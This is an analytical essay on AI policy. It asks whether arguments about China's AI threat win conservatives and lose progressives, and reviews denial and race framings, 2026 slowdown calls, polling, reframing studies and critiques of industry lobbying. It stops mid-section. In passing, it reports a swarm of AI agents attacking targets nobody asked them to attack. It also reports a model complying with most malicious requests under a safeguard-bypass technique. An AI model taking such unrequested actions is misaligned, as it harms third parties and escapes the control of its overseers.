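# Do China-Threat Arguments for AI Safety Win Conservatives and Lose Progressives?

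## What China-threat arguments about AI are and who makes them

A China-threat argument about AI is one that justifies an AI policy by the danger of China gaining or misusing advanced AI. American politicians, executives and campaigners have made such arguments for about a decade, in support of policies as different as banning chip sales and producing more coal. Some of these people work on AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Many people who follow the debate assume that China-threat arguments win conservatives over to AI safety and put progressives off.

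### Denial and race

There are two main China-threat arguments about AI, and most of the confusion comes from treating them as one. Both start from the premise that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. In the denial version, the remedy is to keep chips, models and know-how from China through security rules or export controls (government limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad). In the race version, the remedy is to build AI faster than China does, usually with fewer rules at home.

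Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the denial argument in September 2026, when he asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the race argument against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made AI companies test their powerful models for safety before releasing them. The website warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea.

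The two versions have different implications for the question that matters most to AI safety advocates, which is whether the United States should regulate its own AI companies. Someone can support a ban on selling chips to China and also want strict testing at home, as Amodei does. The race argument weighs against such testing because, on that view, the time it takes helps China.

One can also hold the race version and reject denial. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by spreading its technology around the world. Some people combine the two. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described an "entente" in which allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. Race and denial are different messages, so a finding about how voters react to one may not apply to the other.

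### The parties to the dispute

AI safety advocates have closer ties to the denial argument than to the race argument. According to Transformer, the officials behind the Biden administration's chip controls included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Two research organizations that shaped the administration's thinking, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a focus on global catastrophic risk. Transformer discloses that the foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also its own main funder. But AI safety advocates don't all take the same position on China. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wants the US and China to slow down together.

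AI ethics researchers focus on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. They often want rules for AI companies too, though for different reasons and not always the same rules.

Progressives are the left wing of the Democratic coalition, including its activist groups, not Democrats as a whole. Progressives and anti-war groups worry that talk of a Chinese threat feeds xenophobia, hostility to Asian Americans and militarism. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont took the opposite approach in 2026, when he appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", Transformer reports, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation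 other than the United States set the global standard".

Technology and defense firms were among the first to make the argument, and critics say they use it to win contracts and avoid regulation. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The firms disagree on whether winning requires tighter chip controls, as Anthropic argues, or looser ones, as Nvidia does.

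Politicians of both parties describe AI as a race with China. In January 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the country "is in an AI arms race with China", a remark Mollenkamp describes as routine in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*. Republicans most often use the race to argue for less regulation or faster permits, while Democrats more often attack the Trump administration for letting China buy some American chips. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused it of "ceding our advantages in the AI race". But Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs that committee, has also backed a bill to stop the diversion of AI chips. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told Mollenkamp that the competition is real but that people use the story of a race to "unlock" policies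 that should be judged on their own merits.

### From China's 2017 plan to the AI Action Plan

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, warned at a Senate hearing in the fall of 2016 about ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia. The idea spread the next year, after China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defense and technology circles noticed the plan at once. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook made nearly the full race version of the argument when he told the Senate that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

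In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal body chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter export controls on the machines that make semiconductors. These recommendations combined racing China with denying it technology, two approaches that few people at the time had reason to separate.

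The Biden administration focused on denying China technology. In October 2022 it imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. After ChatGPT appeared the following month, some officials grew more concerned about artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Transformer reconstructs their reasoning as follows. AGI might arrive soon, it might arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first might gain an irreversible advantage. On this reasoning, if all of that were true, slowing China down would be very valuable, and restricting its access to chips would be the obvious way to do it.

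Trump kept the premise but changed the policy. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", cited R1 as evidence that Trump was right to revoke the order, which Sacks said had "hamstrung American AI companies". Several of Trump's advisers also doubted that AGI was near. If it isn't, the US has less reason to cut off China's access to chips and more reason to sell American technology everywhere before China sells its own. Sacks defined winning the AI race as the world running on American technology.

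The administration set out this program in its 2025 AI Action Plan. It wrote that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" and that private companies must therefore be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". It proposed removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster and discouraging states from passing their own AI rules.

People disagree about whether China is running the same race. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national blueprint, does not mention AGI and aims to put AI to use across industry. That counts against the claim that both governments are racing toward superintelligence. It does not settle whether Chinese leadership in AI would be dangerous. It also has no direct bearing on whether the China-threat argument persuades voters, since an argument's truth does not determine its persuasiveness.

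### The slowdown calls of September 2026

Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, argued that the industry should slow the rate at which it makes AI models more capable. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI. The other was that, in a recent incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

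Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic's CEO said that "pacing" does not mean halting, and that the United States could do it without losing its lead. He also used the China threat, writing that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the United States ..." (quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). The most prominent call for a slowdown therefore included the denial version of the China-threat argument.

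Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*). Trump responded within a day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that some guardrails were possible, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). That Monday, he posted that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*).

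Amodei and Trump agreed that China must not take the lead in AI. Amodei concluded that Washington should withhold chips from China and slow American companies down, while Trump concluded that it should not slow them down. An audience that accepts their shared premise still has to choose between these policies.

The two parties' House leaders disagreed less sharply than Trump and Amodei. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge over China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted decisive action to slow AI development and protect the American people. Superville and Tang note that neither offered concrete steps, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive on the issue.

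Like Trump, Beijing was unhappy with Amodei. China's commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and one Chinese commentator whom Stan cites objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. That is a fair description of the plan. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

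When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On September 29 the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House safety accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Wider cooperation with Beijing did not follow, and by October 2 Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

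### Starting views and responses

People commonly assume that China-threat arguments win conservatives over to AI safety but lose progressives. Either claim could be true without the other.

People who believe that China-threat arguments win conservatives and lose progressives can point to polls in which the parties differ. In an AP-NORC survey from October 2026, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it highly important for the government to compete with countries like China on AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about three quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, against about half of Republicans. These differences suggest, but don't show, that a China argument would work on Republicans and backfire on Democrats.

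The inference fails because these are the views people hold before hearing an argument, and the claim is about how far an argument moves them and in which direction. Suppose, for example, that 50% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats support mandatory safety tests for AI models.

| After reading a China argument | Republicans | Democrats | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 55% | 80% | Both rose by 5 points |
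| Case B | 60% | 75% | Republicans rose, Democrats did not move |
| Case C | 60% | 65% | Republicans rose, Democrats fell |
| Case D | 45% | 75% | Republicans fell, Democrats did not move |

The starting gap is 25 points in every case. Case A shows no partisan asymmetry, meaning that Republicans and Democrats respond to the argument in the same way. Case B does show one, but the argument does not reduce support on the left. Only Case C fits the common assumption that the argument wins conservatives and loses progressives. Even there, the figure is an average for all Democrats, which could hide a fall among progressives.

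Case D is plausible. A Republican who cares a great deal about China might hear the argument and conclude, as Trump has, that the country must do without safety tests. The argument might also have no effect because the listener has heard it so often. Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, complained at a hearing in January 2026 that the line about winning the AI race with China had become "commonplace".

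A message test can tell these cases apart. Researchers show the argument to a randomly chosen group, show a second group something else or nothing, and compare the answers. The random choice matters because people who come across China arguments through the news they follow or the politicians they like already differ from people who don't. A trade-off question, which makes people choose between safety rules and a lead over China, is weaker evidence because it shows which goal they rank higher, but not whether hearing about China changed the ranking.

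Even a good message test measures only the reactions of the people who take it. An advocacy group can leave a coalition over an argument that would not have bothered most of its supporters, and a member of Congress can vote against a safety bill even if that argument made the bill more popular with constituents.

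## The case for using the China threat to reach conservatives

Much of what AI safety advocates ask for is regulation, such as mandatory testing and an agency with the power to block a product, and conservatives tend to distrust regulation. They are more willing to let the government act against a foreign military threat. Some of the measures that safety advocates want would also protect the United States from China, so a Republican who would never vote for "AI regulation" might vote for those without having to accept the rest of what progressives want from AI companies.

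Even some critics of China-threat arguments think they work in Washington. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024) warns that treating AI as a contest with China could push Beijing into attacking Taiwan, but it also calls this framing "essentially the only effective contemporary strategy" for winning bipartisan support for government resources. However, Werner was writing about help for the AI industry, and Congress is probably easier to persuade to help the industry than to regulate it.

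### Measures that serve both safety and security

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, combines chip controls and safety rules in one program. He wants to regulate the most powerful AI models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. Outside testers would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Companies would also have to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Democracies would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries.

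Amodei wrote that many of these ideas, including testing before release and export controls, have "a common-sense appeal across the political spectrum". That is plausible for some of them, but safety and security overlap more on some ideas than on others.

| Measure | Why a safety advocate wants it | Why a China hawk might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | A longer lead leaves more time for safety work | China's military gets less computing power |
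| Protection of model weights | Thieves could strip out a model's safeguards | Chinese spies can't take the model |
| Tests for help with cyberattacks and bioweapons | Testers catch dangerous models before release | Enemies can't turn American models into weapons |
| Tests for loss of human control | AI might act against everyone's wishes | China adds little to the case |
| A slower pace of development | Safety work has time to catch up | None: China might catch up too |

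The China threat is most useful as an argument for the first three measures. It is a weak argument for testing AI for loss of control, the danger that most distinguishes AI safety from ordinary security policy, and it is a reason to oppose a slowdown.

A hawk might also object to the tests because they would slow the United States down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of safety advocates' concrete demands at perhaps 1 or 2%, and the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one. If those figures are roughly right, a hawk gives up very little by accepting tests. The estimate doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown by the United States alone.

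### Moral reframing

Psychologists call this approach moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to the audience's moral values instead of one's own. It draws on research suggesting that liberals care most about preventing harm and about fairness, while conservatives care more than liberals do about loyalty, authority and purity. On this theory, a conservative who is unmoved by a warning that AI will harm vulnerable people might respond to a warning that it will leave the country exposed to an enemy.

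Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published the best-known studies of the technique in 2013 and 2015. In one of the 2015 experiments, conservatives who read an argument for same-sex marriage that described gay couples as "proud and patriotic Americans" supported it more than conservatives who read an argument about fairness. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* extended the method to the 2016 presidential election. Conservatives who read a case against Donald Trump supported him less when it appealed to loyalty than when it appealed to fairness. Liberals who read a case against Hillary Clinton supported her less when it appealed to fairness.

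Later evidence is less encouraging. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, a 2016 study, presented environmentalism in terms of conservative values, much as the China argument does for AI safety. In 2026 Voit and colleagues published a failed replication, with methods fixed in advance. Across two studies, the conservative framing did not bridge the gap between liberals and conservatives in environmental attitudes or intentions. Climate messages of all kinds have tended to move Americans by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of support to the 53rd. Advocates can probably expect only a small effect from reframing, if any.

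The China argument is also riskier than the arguments in these experiments. Calling gay couples patriotic gives conservatives a new reason to support same-sex marriage and no obvious new reason to oppose it. Telling them that China might win at AI gives them a reason to protect model weights, but it also gives them a reason to reject rules that slow American companies down, as Trump's answer to Amodei showed.

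### A lead over China as time for safety

Some advocates have an answer to that problem. They argue that a lead over China is what makes caution possible.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, would be extremely hard to control at first, and its developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure it was safe. Whether they could stop would depend on how close China was. If their lead were only two months, Americans would almost certainly race ahead for fear of Beijing, but with two years they could "cash in" part of the lead for extra safety work.

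Aschenbrenner therefore wants to "lock down" the AI companies against spies and build the big computing clusters in the United States. He considers an early safety treaty with China "fanciful" because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win. Under that deal, China would accept limits on dangerous uses of AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference.

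Amodei proposed something similar the same year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted an entente of democracies to scale up quickly, keep chips from their adversaries, and use AI to achieve military superiority, which he called the stick. The carrot would be a share in AI's benefits for countries that joined them. Eventually even the worst adversaries would do better by giving up the contest. Most of the plan is about winning, and a hawk with no interest in AI safety could support nearly all of it.

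Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, directly connected safety to the lead that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. He wrote that the companies should slow down, but by an amount "limited by the lead." According to Stan, Amodei also asked Washington to stop Chinese companies from renting banned computing power in data centers outside China and to crack down on unauthorized distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Shultz (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei also wanted tighter security at AI companies.

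On this view, the size of the American lead limits how much time developers can give to safety work. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, who helped design chip controls in the Biden administration, estimated the lead at six to nine months. He thought it would be about 18 months if Chinese companies were not distilling American models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that an extra year or two for alignment work (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) could greatly reduce the danger. By Chhabra's estimate, the current lead is too short to provide that time. Amodei hopes to make up the difference by keeping chips and know-how from China.

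Anthropic gave a further reason in *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, a May 2026 policy paper. It argued that if Chinese companies were level with American ones or just behind, firms in both countries would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The race version of the China-threat argument is an example of that hesitation.

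A conservative could accept all of this, want a two-year lead over China, and still refuse to give up one of those years for safety. To give up that year, they would also have to believe that AI might escape human control, and the China threat isn't evidence that it might.

### What advocates tell Republicans

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, combined a hawkish message on China with a case for arms control when he testified to a Republican-led House committee in June 2025. His message to Beijing was that America "will out-compete you commercially and militarily", but he also said that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived" (Beall, 2025). He said a treaty might be needed to keep the competition from ending in mutual destruction, and he was open to a narrow dialogue with China on superintelligence and perhaps a deal if the two countries could verify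 it.

Anthropic's testimony to the Senate that December was more conventionally hawkish. Chhabra (2025) said that the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead. He said that China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let it close the gap. He also said that AI companies have a responsibility to put national security first.

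Neither man presented China as a way of getting Republicans to listen, and neither did Amodei or Aschenbrenner. They all said the threat was real. People would say that even if they also had tactics in mind, so we can't infer their motives from their statements. But the position is at least consistent, because an advocate who believes a Chinese lead would be disastrous, and who asks American companies to slow down, has to mention China to be honest about the plan's largest risk, even to an audience that dislikes hearing it.

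### Is the danger asserted or shown?

The honesty defense works only if the danger is real. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but found Amodei's claim about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries can lead in benchmark scores, cyber defense, robotics and the number of factories using AI. Even with a better model, a country needs minerals, factories, engineers and energy to build drones. Bauschard also saw a contradiction in the September essay, where Amodei warns that AI may slip out of human control but assumes that China's AI will obey the Communist Party.

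Amodei discusses this point only briefly in his essay. He writes that Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Shultz objected that Amodei offered no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that recent incidents at American companies hardly look like careful prevention. The second objection is hard to answer, since the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was one of Amodei's reasons for slowing down.

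His defenders can point to fuller arguments elsewhere. In June, Amodei asked readers to imagine a data center holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones and designing weapons, among other tasks. A country three years behind, he wrote, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Aschenbrenner cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which he said the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so a short lead in AI would produce a much longer lead in weapons.

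Anthropic also points to how China uses AI now, citing facial recognition and mass collection of biometric data in Xinjiang, and military purchases of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results. In tests by a US government center using a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic adds that if a Chinese company had been first to build something like Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that finds and combines software flaws by itself, the Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

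This is good evidence that the Chinese government uses AI for repression and military purposes, and that at least one major Chinese model had weak protections against misuse. It doesn't show that Chinese companies are worse at keeping AI under control, which is a different problem from getting it to refuse harmful requests. It also doesn't show that a lead of months would let either country dominate the other. Amodei's comparison uses a three-year gap, several times the lead Anthropic thinks America has. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* judges it unlikely that either country will hold a decisive lead for long.

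As Aschenbrenner says, AI that rapidly improves itself would make a lead of a few months decisive. Amodei believes this self-improvement has begun. People who agree with him have good reason to fear a Chinese lead, but they also have the most reason to fear losing control of American AI. People who expect slower progress can still object to Chinese surveillance and cyberattacks, but they have less reason to think a small lead will settle the balance of power.

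AI safety advocates disagree about the strategy. One prominent advocate, the physicist Max Tegmark, argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente is fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) offers some support for trying diplomacy sooner than Aschenbrenner would. Singer thinks Beijing rejects a slowdown more because of its rivalry with Washington than because its position is permanent, and that it may change its position as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

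The premise about China, though, may be the easiest part of the argument for conservatives to accept. In May 2026 The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, ran an opinion piece attacking Anthropic's *2028* paper. Its writer took for granted that America should beat China and called the geopolitical risks "genuine", but objected that Anthropic was using them to justify rules that would entrench its own market position.

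## The case that the China threat serves technology and defense firms

The Daily Wire accused one company of using China to protect its market position. AI ethics researchers had been making a similar accusation against the whole industry since 2019, when the AI Now Institute, then part of New York University, found that most of the loudest voices talking about an "AI arms race" with China belonged to technology companies and the American defense establishment. A 2023 AI Now paper argued that race talk had made both parties eager for faster AI development and had given companies an argument against stronger rules.

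Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, called the China argument "a really convenient narrative". In remarks that the institute republished, Whittaker said that the argument drew on "a red scare trope" and that it implied accountability, or a pause to consider ethics, would get in the way of winning. On this view, the argument is useful to a company like Facebook because it shifts attention from an awkward question, whether the company mishandles personal data, to an easy one, whether America should lose to China.

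### Antitrust, privacy and public money

According to the 2023 paper, companies and their allies had used the race with China as an argument in debates over antitrust, data privacy and industrial policy (government support for chosen industries).

The most detailed evidence comes from antitrust debates. A photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes when he testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. His prepared answer, if asked about splitting up Facebook, was that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said in 2019 that China's big technology companies "are not going to be broken up". In 2021, as the House considered several antitrust bills, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper calling the bills a threat to national security. Twelve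 former security officials followed with a similar letter. Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

China was meanwhile fining two of its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent. Sandberg may still have been right, since China fined these companies rather than breaking them up, but Beijing clearly did not think that competing with America required leaving its companies alone. President Biden also rejected the argument, writing in a 2021 executive order that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". But Congress passed none of the bills.

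The argument against privacy rules was that American companies would fall behind if they had to ask people's permission to use their data, because Chinese companies didn't have to. Zuckerberg said this about facial recognition in 2018, and an official of the US Chamber of Commerce said something similar about a federal privacy bill in 2022. The institute replied that China was a poor example of a country without rules for companies, since it had a growing body of data protection law while the United States had no general federal privacy law. The institute did not claim that China enforced its rules well, or deny that the Chinese state spies on its citizens.

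The institute complains that an industrial policy program meant to reduce the dominance of a few large companies would have paid those companies. The National Security Commission on AI had itself warned that they were absorbing the talent and computing power that smaller ones needed. One proposed remedy was a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers around the country access to data and computing. But the government planned to obtain the computing through partnerships with private companies, which in practice meant renting it from the same few firms.

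### From avoiding rules to receiving support

By 2025 the AI Now Institute thought companies had gone from using the China threat to keep government away to using it to get government help, including investment, subsidies and easier construction of data centers. The institute called this "AI arms race 2.0". OpenAI, for example, told Washington that letting AI companies train on copyrighted work was a matter of national security. The institute traced the change to the Biden administration, which attached some conditions to its support, such as the use of renewable energy. Trump later dropped many of those conditions.

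Companies also moved closer to the military. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta offered its Llama models for national security work that November. Google had banned the use of its AI for weapons and surveillance after employees protested in 2018, but it dropped the ban in February 2025. It is hard to fine a company that the government regards as a strategic asset, and even harder to break it up. The institute fears that such companies will become too strategically important to fail, as some banks were too big to fail.

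The institute counts export controls among the measures that boost dominant AI firms, so its position conflicts with both the denial and race versions of the China-threat argument. But it also calls the new arms race a "double-edged sword", because chip controls closed a large market to Nvidia and angered Oracle.

### The anti-war argument

Anti-war critics agree about who profits and also worry about what the products do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in comments the institute posted that companies were using the race to "avert safety and security scrutiny within military applications" while promising defense technologies that nobody had shown to work. The podcast Computer Says Maybe describes "Beat China" as permission to put AI into the most dangerous situations as fast as possible, regardless of the effect on the military's own safety practices or on humanitarian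 law.

*Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, a 2024 article in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favors a more restrained foreign policy, explains why the AI race might be worse than earlier arms races. Governments controlled the development of nuclear weapons, but most AI breakthroughs come from companies, so the people warning Washington about the race often sell the technology for it. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission that declared the race, and in 2023 he founded a company to develop attack drones for Ukraine. The commission had complained that the government moved at "human speed, not machine speed", but if slowness is the main danger, there is always a reason to put off checking whether a weapon works safely.

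This argument is serious, but there is little direct evidence for it. Responsible Statecraft concedes that military secrecy prevents outsiders from identifying cases where someone set safety aside. It cites OpenAI instead, where Jan Leike, the head of a safety team, resigned in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI was under commercial pressure, mostly from American rivals. Military pressure may plausibly have the same effect, but Leike's case doesn't show that it does.

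*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, fall 2026) describes a loop in which claims about a race lead governments to spend money and restrict trade, and people then cite both as proof of the race. Its example is the chip used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. Nvidia made this weaker chip for China because of American export controls. When DeepSeek trained a strong model on it, American officials took that as a reason for more controls, while Chinese state media concluded that the controls had failed. The essay's comparison of reactions also covers users of Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu. It is good evidence about how people interpret events to fit a story, but it doesn't show whether the controls slowed DeepSeek down.

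Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) accused the government and technology companies of using fear of China to sell the AI buildout to skeptical Americans. An essay that Common Dreams ran that summer argued that people who live near a proposed data center can't debate its effects on water, electricity prices and pollution if the developer can dismiss each question as "helping China". It called the race "a convenient lie" and said the real contest was "us versus Big Tech". An AI safety advocate who makes a China argument would have to persuade progressives who share this view, many of whom have already heard the argument from a company that wanted to build nearby.

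### What the companies said and what they got

The record supports much of this argument. According to Transformer, which cites The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including those on data centers, government purchases of AI and copyright.

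The clearest examples among defense firms are Palantir, which sells data and AI software to militaries, and Scale AI. Both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received a $249 million deal in 2022.

The dates don't always support reading this as cause and effect. *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, the AI Now Institute's timeline of such statements, records that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House Armed Services subcommittee in July 2023 that the country fastest at integrating new technology into warfare wins. That testimony can't have led to a contract signed in 2022. Perhaps Wang hoped for more contracts, or perhaps Scale had taken up defense work because it already believed in the threat.

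The campaigns against regulation are easier to interpret because their sponsors said what they wanted:

- **SB 1047.** Besides warning about China, the website that Andreessen Horowitz funded against this California bill asked residents to contact their legislators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- **The American Edge Project.** Meta had put more than $85 million into this advocacy group by 2024, according to Responsible Statecraft, and its advertisements described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". It ran more in 2025 on Facebook and television. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.
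- **Leading the Future.** Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched this super PAC, a political committee that can spend without limit on elections, in August 2025. It raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".
- **Paid influencers.** In the spring of 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a group with backing from technology figures had paid influencers to make videos casting China as a technological threat. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, placed the videos in a wider pattern of blaming China for resistance to the industry at home.

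The influencer videos are probably the best evidence for the critics' suspicion. A television advertisement usually names its sponsor, but a viewer who hears about China from a favorite influencer may take it for that person's own opinion and not ask who paid for it.

Companies also use the race argument against bills that have little to do with the most powerful models. California's AB 1018 would regulate automated decisions about people. *The United States*, part of the Dutch research group SOMO's work on corporate lobbying, draws on an interview with Samantha Gordon of the nonprofit TechEquity to describe how companies presented the bill as an obstacle in the race with China. Legislators delayed the vote in 2025. AI ethics advocates find the argument cynical because it is hard to see how China would gain from Californians having more protection against unfair automated decisions.

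AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both set new highs for their own federal lobbying in early 2026, though they disagree about chips and much else. These totals don't show how much of the spending went to arguments about China.

*When the Chips are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the most systematic attempt to connect the China-threat story with the spending. It traces the history of how technology companies and investors used the race to advance policies ranging from export controls to military partnerships and lighter regulation. Lu's article for Transformer, which draws heavily on the paper, compares what companies told Congress and the public with the contracts they won and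 the government jobs that went to people from their circle.

This method can show that companies had a motive, made the argument repeatedly and often got what they wanted, but not how much the argument contributed. Nobody knows how the fight over SB 1047 would have ended without the China advertisements, and Responsible Statecraft acknowledges that the bill's opponents also made economic arguments about innovation. The companies at least think the China argument helps. Hashim told the magazine that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot because it works. The investor Marc Andreessen said that policymakers who favored regulating AI changed their position once he brought up China.

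There is also a dispute about who started the China-threat narrative. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed the academic and policy literature and found that the main driver was "securitisation", the habit of treating an issue as one of national security, which it attributes to state actors and policy pundits. If this is right, the companies took advantage of a fear that governments would have had anyway. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Because senators from both parties already held this view, Altman, a witness, only needed to ask for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

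### Can a self-serving claim be true?

The critics sometimes conclude that a claim is false because it benefits the people who make it, but such a claim can still be true.

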